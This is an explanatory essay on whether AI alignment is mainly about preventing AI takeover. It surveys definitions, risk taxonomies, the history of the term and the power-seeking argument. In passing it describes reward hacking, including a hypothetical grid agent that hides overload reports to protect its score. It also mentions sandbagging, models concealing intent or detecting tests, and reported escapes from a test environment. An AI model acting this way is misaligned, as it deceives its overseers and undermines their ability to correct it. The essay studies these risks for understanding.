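# Is AI alignment chiefly about advanced systems that could take control of the future?

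## The question and the terms it turns on

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people who design or use them intend. Many people in the field hold that its main subject is a future danger, that AI systems at or above human ability could take control of the future away from people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, warns that if AI systems come to outsmart humans, and many of them pursue goals that conflict with human interests, they may prefer a world they fully control and may disempower the people who try to stop them.

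Others think the greater dangers are systems that fail at their tasks, people who use working systems to do harm, or a slow, unplanned shift of decisions from humans to machines. After OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (September 2026) reported sharp differences among analysts. Peter Slattery of MIT took the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously but was unsure how far AI could speed up its own improvement. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University called the media hype around existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects) "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening".

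### Models, agents and general intelligence

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new content, and most models today learn to do this from data. A system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review for policymakers, draws this distinction and uses "agent" for a system that takes actions and uses tools to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. An agent that reads an invoice and pays it can make errors that take effect before anyone has looked at them, whereas a chatbot that only drafts a reply to the invoice leaves the decision to its user.

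Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The exact thresholds vary considerably. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence above large groups of human experts on virtually all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor, GPT-5, 57 percent. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for a system that equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

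*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts. One of them defines AGI by the ability to form and pursue complex goals without a human specifying the methods, rather than by task performance. The distinction matters because a system could answer every examination question as well as a graduate and still have no lasting goals, in which case the usual argument for expecting a takeover would not apply to it.

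### Alignment, control and takeover

In its plainest sense, alignment means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. The word "try" distinguishes misalignment, in which a system competently pursues something its designers or users did not intend, from incompetence, in which a system causes harm because it cannot do its task. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, call harm from misalignment "misdirected competence". They also find that "alignment" is used for three rival concepts, only one of which concerns takeover.

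The definition also leaves open whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. These intentions can conflict. For example, a system that helps a user commit fraud is aligned with that user but with few other people.

Alignment differs from control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable, but that enough safeguards might also keep an unaligned one controllable. For example, an agent with bad goals might be controllable if it had no network connection and a person had to approve each of its commands.

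Loss of control is any situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Some published definitions are much broader than this one, and others are much narrower. Uuk and colleagues say control has failed once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An erratic chatbot might meet that condition, although their review of the evidence covers only systems that seek power. They also grade failures by severity and reversibility. A minor and easily reversible lapse is a "deviation", a severe but reversible one is "bounded" loss of control, and a severe and lasting one is "strict" loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases near the top of that scale, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They call the loss active if the systems themselves undermine oversight,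 and passive if people come to rely on AI so heavily that human control erodes. Surveys and laws that mention loss of control may therefore refer to quite different events.

Takeover is the extreme form, in which AI systems seize so much power against human wishes that humans can no longer decide their own future. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes it from two other ways people could lose power. In a human power grab, a person or small group uses obedient AI systems to take control of a state or more. In the other, AI spreads through so many activities that people can no longer understand or shape what happens. This last possibility resembles what other writers call gradual disempowerment, where people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power.

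Bales also asks what humans would lose in a takeover. AI systems might exercise illegitimate power over what people do (domination), destroy people's capacity to build good lives (incapacitation), or remove humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation (disenfranchisement). The usual definition of takeover is closest to disenfranchisement, which requires neither extinction nor material hardship.

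### Two ways of dividing the risks

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An accident is harm that nobody intended, whether it came from incompetence, misalignment or the way someone deployed the system. By 2019 these two categories were the prevailing way to sort AI risks, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that they covered only the last step in a chain of causes. They added structural risk, which is harm that arises from competition, incentives or dependence among many actors rather than from one system or user.

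Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one much-debated interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and so helped to start and widen the war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as their builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to track submarines and missiles, a state might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to strike back, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. They distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. Restraining a malicious user or making an engineer more careful can sharply reduce the chance of misuse or an accident, but changing one person's behaviour leaves a structural risk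 roughly the same.

Shah and colleagues divide the field into four areas because each calls for different remedies. Misuse occurs when a user instructs a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and a mistake occurs when it causes such harm unknowingly. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or making one system safer would not have prevented the harm.

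"Knowingly" has an unusually broad sense here, covering any cause of the harm that is present in the system or its training process, whether or not the system could put it into words. A model that marks down loan applicants from a minority group is misaligned on this definition, because the bias is in the model. A joke about death that reaches a user at a funeral counts instead as a mistake, because the system had no information about where the user was. Misalignment in this sense ranges from unfair lending to takeover, so an instance of it is not necessarily an early sign of takeover.

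The two schemes line up as follows.

| Source of the harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A user who intends it | Misuse | Misuse |
| A system pursuing something its developer did not intend | Accident | Misalignment |
| A system lacking skill or information | Accident | Mistake |
| Competition or incentives among many actors | Structure | Structural risk |

The two schemes agree on the first and last rows. In the middle, the older scheme puts a takeover in the same category as a self-driving car that misreads a junction, so it is poorly suited to this question. The newer scheme also has a gap, because its definition of misuse requires the user to act against the developer's intent. That definition would exclude a company head who seized power with the company's own obedient system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as unethical use by people, which would include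 this case.

### A hospital loses power

Suppose an AI agent running the local power grid is trying to keep the supply going but has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance. It overloads the line and burns it out, and a hospital loses power. Shah and colleagues use a nearly identical example to illustrate a mistake. Ordinary safety engineering can address this kind of failure by giving the agent the maintenance records, improving its abilities, putting an independent check between its commands and the switches, and letting it run one district before it runs a city.

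Suppose instead that the agent had the records all along. Its developer trained it with a score that fell whenever it reported an overload, so it learned to protect the score by withholding the reports. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. The line still burns out, but making the agent more capable would not solve the problem, because it might then hide the readings better. The developer has to fix the score, find a way to check what the agent leaves out, and restrict what it can do unsupervised. Jha and colleagues describe a general conflict of this kind. Reducing models' false statements can prevent harm from incompetence, but researchers concerned with takeover may object because it also makes the models more competent.

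A criminal could cause the blackout with an AI system that worked perfectly. He could ask it for a way into the utility's control computers, then cut the supply and demand a ransom. To prevent this, the developer can train the model to refuse such requests, monitor accounts for signs of an attack, limit dangerous abilities to vetted users and protect the model from theft. The utility can fix the hole in its software. Making the system follow its user's wishes more closely would only help the criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend a broader version of this point in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They think misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but also that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They argue that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

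In the last version, several suppliers compete to run the grid. The utility buys on price and delivery date, so each supplier cuts months from its testing, and any supplier that tested in full would lose the contract to a rival. The winning agent has a fault, and the line burns out. Engineers can repair that fault, but the next product will be built under the same competitive pressure. A rule that binds all the bidders would help, such as a compulsory test before connection to the grid or liability for outages.

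The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 does not fit these categories well. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Nobody intended the death, so it counts as an accident, but a better vision system would not have prevented it because engineers had disabled the brake under career and market pressure.

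*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) responds to such overlaps by dropping accidents as a category. It keeps misuse, misalignment and systemic risks as causes, and treats accidents and competitive races as amplifiers of all three. It also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. Any count of harms by type therefore depends partly on the sorting rules. The Uber crash, for example, could correctly be listed under either accidents or structural risks.

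### Three readings of "chiefly"

The claim that alignment is chiefly about takeover could be about the word "alignment", about danger or about research. If it is about the word, the claim is that "alignment" means, or mostly means, preventing AI systems from seizing control. Definitions and the history of usage are evidence for or against this, but they don't show how likely a takeover is, because the people who coined a term may have been wrong to expect the catastrophe they had in mind.

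As a claim about danger, the thesis is that takeover is the greatest threat from AI. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and they describe loss of control as having uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. Records of past errors and frauds are good evidence about the damage AI does now, but they give limited help in assessing takeover, because a takeover that permanently ended human control could not appear in them beforehand. Severity alone does not show that takeover is the greatest threat either, since other routes, including a human power grab, might also lead to permanent loss.

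Jha and colleagues argue that this part of the dispute is about facts as well as values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they reason, so researchers who put other aims first must find it implausible. That doesn't quite follow, because a researcher's choice of topic is weak evidence of what she expects. She may think takeover quite possible and still work on biased lending, either because that harm is already here or because she has the right skills for it.

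As a claim about research, the statement means that preventing takeover is the technical problem that sets alignment apart, or the hardest one it contains. Shah and colleagues partly support this. They set mistakes aside because, they argue, testing and similar practices already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. They call misalignment an open problem. Present methods may largely suffice, effective oversight of superhuman systems may be impossible, or the difficulty could lie anywhere in between. Laboratory experiments are most relevant to this reading. A model that hides its actions from a monitor in a test gives researchers a problem to work on, but the test alone does not show how often the same thing would happen in a power company or how much damage it would do. A regulator could accept that the deceptive grid agent is the hardest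 case for engineers and still have good reason to spend most of her budget on the criminal.

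## What the word "alignment" has been used to mean

People feared a machine takeover long before anyone spoke of "alignment". In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Jha and colleagues trace the concern from Turing through scattered remarks in later decades to more sustained work in the 2000s and 2010s. Researchers began using the word "alignment" near the end of that history and soon disagreed about its scope. Their usage is the main evidence for judging the first reading of "chiefly", that alignment simply means preventing AI systems from seizing control.

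### The first definitions

In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, released a research plan originally titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In the plan, later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They had takeover in mind, reasoning that because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, a superintelligent system would by default have reasons to take resources from people and to deceive anyone who might correct it.

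Soares and Fallenstein's definition still requires more than the absence of a takeover. A superintelligent system that left people in charge but reliably pursued something harmful would not count as aligned. One of their examples involves no struggle for power. Engineers used a search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but the algorithm instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They took this as a small case of a general problem, that a search process can find shortcuts its designers never considered.

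Yudkowsky explained the focus on superintelligence in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) by arguing that more powerful minds have larger effects, so the most important issues concern the most powerful minds, whether or not they will arrive soon. In a talk at Stanford the following year, *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), he asked whether someone who could formally specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to safely move one strawberry onto a plate. Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" to about this time.

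Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, used the word in a wider sense. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* quotes his warning that a system's utility function, the measure of success it acts on, may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". In a 2014 statement that the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, Russell feared that a highly capable decision maker could have an irreversible effect on humanity. But he also wrote that, for practical reasons, researchers would have to solve the value alignment problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that operate among people. In his 2015 contribution to Edge, an online magazine, he wrote that he expected economic incentives to push the industry towards a solution. Russell (2017) repeated both points in conference slides and gave errors in classifying photographs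 as an example.

### From superintelligence to chatbots

"Safety" was meanwhile becoming the broader word. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a 2026 essay by a former research director at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the word's adoption around 2015 as an attempt to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with problems such as self-driving car crashes. The essay's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper that presented its subject as accidents. Around the same time, others who feared extinction began to use "AI alignment" for the specific danger of a superintelligent system going rogue.

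In a 2021 doctoral thesis, the same essayist called "alignment" the term more specific to existential risk. Since then, "alignment" and "safety" have nearly swapped meanings. By 2026, a researcher had told the essayist, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously called his subject "AI control", gave a more exact definition in 2018. He wrote that an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. In his analogy, a human assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned with her even if she prefers oranges. Teaching him her tastes would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned.

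This definition is narrower than its predecessors because it leaves out incompetence and the question of which goals are good. An AI system that tried to protect its user from manipulation by other AI systems and failed would still be aligned, although some of Christiano's critics thought that problem just as urgent. The definition is also wider because it has no threshold of intelligence and doesn't mention power, so even a weak system that pursued a trivial goal against its operator's wishes would be misaligned.

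The difference between trying and succeeding became commercially important with GPT-3, a 2020 language model that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next piece of text. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the second half of the 2026 essay, a user could get a French translation of "apple" by typing a list of fruits with their French names and letting the model continue it, but the model wasn't disposed to follow plain instructions, even when it had the ability to carry them out. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) described a way to train models to do what users ask. Jha and colleagues quote its statement that language models produced untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and so "are not aligned with their users".

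That sentence combines two kinds of failure. A model may answer untruthfully because it lacks the right information, or it may have the information and not give it. Christiano would count training a model to follow instructions it already understands as alignment, and teaching it to understand them better as improving its capability. In the InstructGPT usage, which much of the industry adopted, both count as alignment. When OpenAI began work in 2023 on systems far more capable than people, it used a new word, "superalignment". *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives two reasons why present methods might fail on such systems. Smarter systems may be able to trick their overseers, and if AI systems design their successors, those successors may work quite differently from anything researchers have tested.

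### Christiano and Casper on near-term uses

In late 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano published an essay that separated alignment from its near-term applications. His main reason for working on alignment was the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction, which he put at around 10 to 20 percent. He agreed that current systems were misaligned, since they made up facts and sometimes helped users break the law against their developers' wishes, and he thought these systems were useful for research. But he worried that if companies presented bland, inoffensive chatbots as the great success of alignment, people who disliked such chatbots might turn against the whole field, including its efforts to prevent extinction.

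Christiano's examples do not fit his own definition well. A chatbot that makes up a fact because it has no better information could still be trying to do what its designers want. ChatGPT's habit of defending an invented claim after a user had challenged it was a more telling example, but even that might come from ignorance. A definition based on what a system is trying to do is hard to apply when nobody can inspect the system's goals directly.

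Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, replied that he did not object to the worry but thought near-term problems deserved much more emphasis. He argued that harms from existing systems matter in themselves and that work on them produces methods that will be useful later. For example, making self-driving cars safe requires better ways to detect and handle unusual situations. Improving recommender systems, which choose what people see online, requires methods for telling what people want from what they only seem to want. Laws against discriminatory AI could create a body of regulation that later slows the release of dangerous systems. Casper also thought that alignment researchers had needlessly made enemies by dismissing people who worked on present harms, and that this caused more backlash than inoffensive chatbots did.

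Christiano agreed with most of this but defended the distinction with an example from his own research. He was working on anomaly detection, a way to identify when a model produces an answer abnormally. A reader who took this for an attempt to prevent car crashes would reasonably ask why he didn't study which failures cause crashes. He was interested in two other problems. A model might report what a human would say rather than what is true, or it might detect when it is being tested and behave differently otherwise. Neither problem is likely to be serious for a self-driving car, partly because engineers can independently check what was on the road.

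Casper answered that any misaligned model behaves badly on some inputs, so a tool good enough to find those inputs should help with cars as well. That is probably true of a general method for finding bad inputs. But a method for detecting dishonesty would do little for a car that hits a cyclist because its camera missed her, since that failure involves no deception. The exchange therefore supports a limited overlap in methods, but it gives no reason to merge the two problems, and Casper did not ask for that.

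### Carlsmith on what it would take to solve the problem

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith defines success largely as the absence of AI takeover. He starts from two goals. "Safety" means avoiding a loss-of-control scenario, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' and users' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet and leave people sidelined or dead. "Benefits" means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do. Carlsmith sees the tension between these goals as the core of the problem, because pursuing the benefits endangers safety.

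He uses "loss of control" to mean takeover, a word he likes less because it suggests a single coordinated seizure. Many AI systems with different aims might misbehave separately, compete and trade with one another, and still end up with all the power. He compares this to how humans came to dominate other species without any one group planning it.

On his account, people fail on alignment if and only if they fail on safety. They avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents, as is the case now. They handle it if they build such agents but can safely use them only for limited work, such as mathematical research in a locked-down environment. They solve it if they build the agents, learn to draw out their main useful abilities safely, stay safe and gain the benefits. Giving up the benefits for safety would be a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

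Unlike Christiano, Carlsmith deliberately leaves an AI system's motives out of the definition. Under his definition, the problem would be solved if outside restrictions let people use a superintelligent agent's abilities safely, whatever the agent wanted. He also rejects several stricter tests, such as requiring that a solution last forever or that the agents share the values people would hold after ideal reflection.

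Many disasters could still happen after alignment in this sense has succeeded. An AI general that obeys a dictator's order to invade a neighbouring country has not gone rogue, and neither has a system that tries to destroy the world because a doomsday cult designed it to. People might also hand over power voluntarily and regret it, a case that Carlsmith thinks has received too much attention in discussions of alignment. He says explicitly that he is defining one version of the alignment problem, so his essay shows that a takeover-centred meaning is coherent and useful to some researchers, but not that it is the only proper one.

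### Six problems or three ideals

Peli Grietzer went further in *The Problem With the Word "Alignment"* (2024), which he wrote for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. He denied that there was any single alignment problem. People concerned with AI risk, he found, used the name for at least six different tasks:

- preventing takeover by AI agents that develop goals of their own;
- making the reasoning of AI systems intelligible to people;
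- making systems good at solving problems as their users or designers specify them;
- ensuring that AI strengthens human agency and does not erode it;
- getting advanced agents to learn what humans value;
- ensuring that AI has good long-term effects on society.

Anyone who treats one of these as the whole problem assumes a theory about how it relates to the rest. Grietzer mainly disputed a view he associated with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 2010s. On this view, an AI that learned human values would be safe and good for the world, and one that did not would try to take over. He thought both claims were wrong. An AI may not need complete knowledge of human values to treat people well, since people treat their friends well without fully knowing what those friends value. Complete knowledge may also not be enough, because a system can model human values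 accurately without caring about them.

Grietzer also described a dispute over the third task. Many mainstream researchers see steady progress on it as alignment work, while people at the centre of the AI risk community call it capabilities research with a safety label. He wanted each side to say how it thinks progress on reliability affects the chance of takeover.

Tushita Jha, whose internal writings inspired that essay, is also the first author of the 2026 paper, so the two are not independent. The later paper reduces the list to three ideals according to what researchers want to align, and with what.

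| Ideal | What researchers want to align | With what | Harms it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's measurable behaviour on tasks | The developer's intentions | No particular kind |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use | An outside moral or social standard | Incompetence or misdirected competence |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of AGI or superintelligence | Goals that do not lead to takeover | Misdirected competence |

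Under task reliability, a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the best possible output, so a weak translation is a failure of alignment. Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens undesirable social trends. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its owner wanted can be misaligned in this sense if its users become addicted. Under takeover avoidance, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable outcomes or steers the world towards them. The formal definition is broader than the name suggests, because a system could steer towards something undesirable without any prospect of taking power.

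Christiano's definition doesn't fit easily into any of the three rows. Like the first, it concerns intentions, but its test is the system's motives, while the test for task reliability is results. It also covers motives that have nothing to do with takeover. The scheme is useful for sorting research programmes, but it leaves out one of the field's most careful definitions.

Jha and colleagues claim that the ideals can conflict. Their example is hallucination, in which a model makes false statements. Reducing hallucination reduces social harm but also makes the model more competent, so researchers concerned with takeover may object unless other safeguards come with it. A more competent model could understand its own situation better, which might help it evade its overseers or "sandbag", meaning deliberately underperform on a test.

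Another conflict arises because developers can check whether a model completes a given task more easily than they can check every way it might go wrong. After OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, for example, observers noted that these models hallucinated more than the company's GPT-4.5. A model can hallucinate more even as it improves on mathematical tests, so whether it has progressed depends on which ideal is used to judge it. Similarly, a developer can train a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable, but the model may simply have learned to hide its intent.

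The hallucination case has been argued but not yet measured. Jha and colleagues list as an open research question how often reducing hallucination increases abilities relevant to scheming. They also conclude too much from such conflicts when they say that no single ideal could unify concepts that one intervention pushes in opposite directions. A drug may lower a patient's blood pressure and damage her kidneys, yet both effects bear on her health. The conflicts do show that "more aligned" can be an incomplete description, just as "healthier" would be for that patient.

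Jha and colleagues take more seriously an objection from "good enough" convergence, which holds that the ideals sometimes diverge but mostly support each other in practice. They accept that some projects serve several ideals at once. Removing harmful material from training data may help with both social harm and takeover, with little loss of useful abilities, and so may testing by outside experts. But they reply that even these tests vary greatly. An official worried about discrimination might receive an audit of whether a model can copy itself to other computers, and one worried about takeover might receive an audit for discrimination. Anyone who claims that the ideals broadly agree therefore needs to argue for it, and Jha and colleagues have found no such argument in the published literature.

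That reply only partly succeeds. Ordering the wrong audit is a serious confusion, but the two audits don't conflict, since the official could order both. Jha and colleagues also haven't shown that real conflicts are common. They point to evidence that the ethics and safety communities mostly cite their own work, but they concede that citation patterns cannot show whether the communities' aims are incompatible.

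### Whether the first meaning should decide

Supporters of the narrow sense often appeal to the word's history. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* says the word was invented for the hard technical problem in preventing an AI-caused extinction. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) attributes the term to Russell, in about 2014, and says it originally meant the problem of building minds that would lead to good outcomes if they became strongly superhuman.

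The record supports them on motive, since MIRI's writers and Russell were worried about highly capable systems, and MIRI's definition applied only to those. It does not support the stricter claim that the word originally meant preventing takeover. Soares and Fallenstein required beneficial goals, and Russell, who supposedly invented the term, wanted the same work done for relatively unintelligent machines. Christiano himself has said that alignment never meant only that AI doesn't kill everyone. Even Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the early discussion, later explained alignment without mentioning catastrophe. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes him describing it as making increasingly capable systems serve their builders' goals.

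Even a clear origin would not settle the question. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations, but it is now correct to use it for a machine. An older meaning matters in practice only when people still rely on it, for instance when a donor funds alignment work to prevent an AI takeover and the recipient spends the money on making a shopping assistant more polite.

### The case for a narrow word and the case for a broad one

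*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* bases its argument on this kind of confusion. It distinguishes "product alignment", getting current systems to do roughly what people ask, from alignment that would hold for a superintelligence. Companies can hire for product alignment, measure it quickly and profit from it, so it attracts most of the effort. Success with current systems may then create false confidence, because a superhuman agent could recognise an experiment and falsify the data, and a failed trial might leave no one able to run another.

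By the essay's severe standard, a system is not aligned in what the essay presents as the original sense if someone can use it to write code that breaks another model's safeguards and enables dangerous research. One commenter objected that safety researchers need to produce such code to study defences, so a system that always refused would obstruct legitimate work. Another noted that society could restrict dangerous research by other means, such as the surveillance it applies to nuclear weapons. These objections weaken the proposed test but not the warning about extrapolating from today's products.

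The broad usage also has a practical defence, because it lets researchers measure alignment directly in the systems they have. They could not yet do this if the word were reserved for superintelligence. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) holds that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" rather than an AI loving humanity, and on this view researchers can test for it now. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but that the improvement has not kept pace with the higher stakes. Someone can therefore use the word broadly and still think the larger danger remains.

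*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* lists confusions caused by mixing the word's meanings, rather than trying to restore one meaning. Developers call a model aligned when it merely seems so to them, although proving that it can be trusted is a separate and perhaps harder problem. They speak of alignment as something a model has or lacks, but every model misbehaves sometimes and nobody knows how much is too much. The word covers both a tool that follows instructions and an agent whose values are good enough for people to give it lasting power. People take success with present methods as a sign that those methods will work on superintelligence, without evidence that they will. People also assume that solving alignment would prevent catastrophe, although aligned systems could help carry out a coup or serve companies that care only about profit.

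According to the essay, all these confusions make the situation look better than it is. But the broad usage can also make it look worse. If a researcher calls a chatbot misaligned because it invents references, a reader who knows only the older sense may take this as evidence of a coming takeover, even though the chatbot may only be poor at recalling books.

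## The theoretical case that takeover is the central danger

No AI system has taken over, so people who regard takeover as the central danger rely mainly on an argument about what future systems would do. They argue that companies will build highly capable agents because such agents are useful. Training may give some of these agents goals that nobody intended, and power is useful for achieving most goals. An agent that understands its situation has reason to behave well until it can take control, and if it does, people may not get a second chance. Critics have disputed each step. Because the conclusion depends on all of them, a serious weakness in any one would lower the risk considerably.

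### Why anyone would build such agents

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand fairly accurately the effects of gaining or losing power over people.

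The reason to expect such systems is economic. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues that people will want AI that can take a broad objective and work out how to achieve it. He compares this to a car owner who tells a mechanic that the engine makes an odd noise and leaves the rest to him, which is easier than diagnosing the fault and dictating each step. Today's language models are not especially agentic on their own, but Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that developers can place one inside a larger system that turns a user's objective into a plan, carries it out and adjusts to the results. International rivalry adds to the pressure to build such systems. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that if the United States and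 China race to build AGI, both may cut back on safety and lose control of what they build.

Carlsmith puts a 20 percent chance on the incentives turning out weak, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the valuable work without any of them planning strategically. Gallow's doubt is more basic. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he asks why a system that plays chess, writes emails and directs air traffic would want anything, when most technology does its job without wanting anything, but he sets the question aside for the sake of argument. One answer is that the takeover argument depends only on how a system behaves. A system that keeps finding ways round obstacles to the same outcome could be dangerous whether or not it has desires in the human sense. This answer doesn't show, however, that a trained system would keep pursuing one outcome for months or years.

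### How training could produce unintended goals

One route to an unintended goal is reward hacking. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. Another route is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other settings. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to pursue the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

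Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found much stronger evidence for reward hacking, which she calls specification gaming, than for goal misgeneralisation. Reward hacking was well established and had already harmed people. For example, a healthcare system used predicted costs as a stand-in for illness. Because less money was spent on Black patients' care, it rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic conditions. Every example of goal misgeneralisation she found came from a demonstration, and none had caused real-world harm. Researchers could also see only how a system behaved, so they could not tell whether it had learned a wrong goal or just a poor rule of thumb.

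Her review predates most of the laboratory experiments covered in a later section. Its interviews are still informative, because she spoke only to researchers who work on existential risk from AI, and most of them considered the evidence for misaligned power-seeking at least somewhat speculative. One thought that existing systems were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking, and that the argument relied on more capable systems becoming more goal-directed.

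Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but denies that this does much to support the argument. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires a system that places so little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much on some other goal, that it would accept disempowerment to achieve that goal. He thinks capable models are unlikely to go this badly wrong by misunderstanding people. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave every living person tumours to test treatments on them. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

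That is a good answer to stories about machines that take instructions too literally, but a weaker one to Grietzer's point that a system can know what people value without caring about it. A model with bad goals and a good grasp of morality would also have refused, since the questioner plainly wanted to hear a refusal.

### Why most goals would make power useful

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would have reasons to seek many of the same things, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists survival, preserving one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Tarsney illustrates survival with Russell's line, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," and observes that most of the list falls under the heading of power.

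In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize this argument mathematically. In a simplified version of their reasoning, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room that leaves two other outcomes open. There are six ways to rank the three outcomes. Shutting down ranks first in two of them, and one of the room's outcomes ranks first in the other four. An agent with a randomly chosen ranking is therefore twice as likely to enter the room as to shut down.

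The full result concerns agents that move through a finite set of states and collect a reward in each. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. V\* is the total reward the agent would get by acting optimally from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps power finite when the agent cares about the distant future. Power in this sense is roughly how well an agent could expect to do from a given position before anyone knows its goals. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state leaves open every option that another does and more, it has at least as much power under most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Permanent shutdown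 has little power because it leaves almost no options open.

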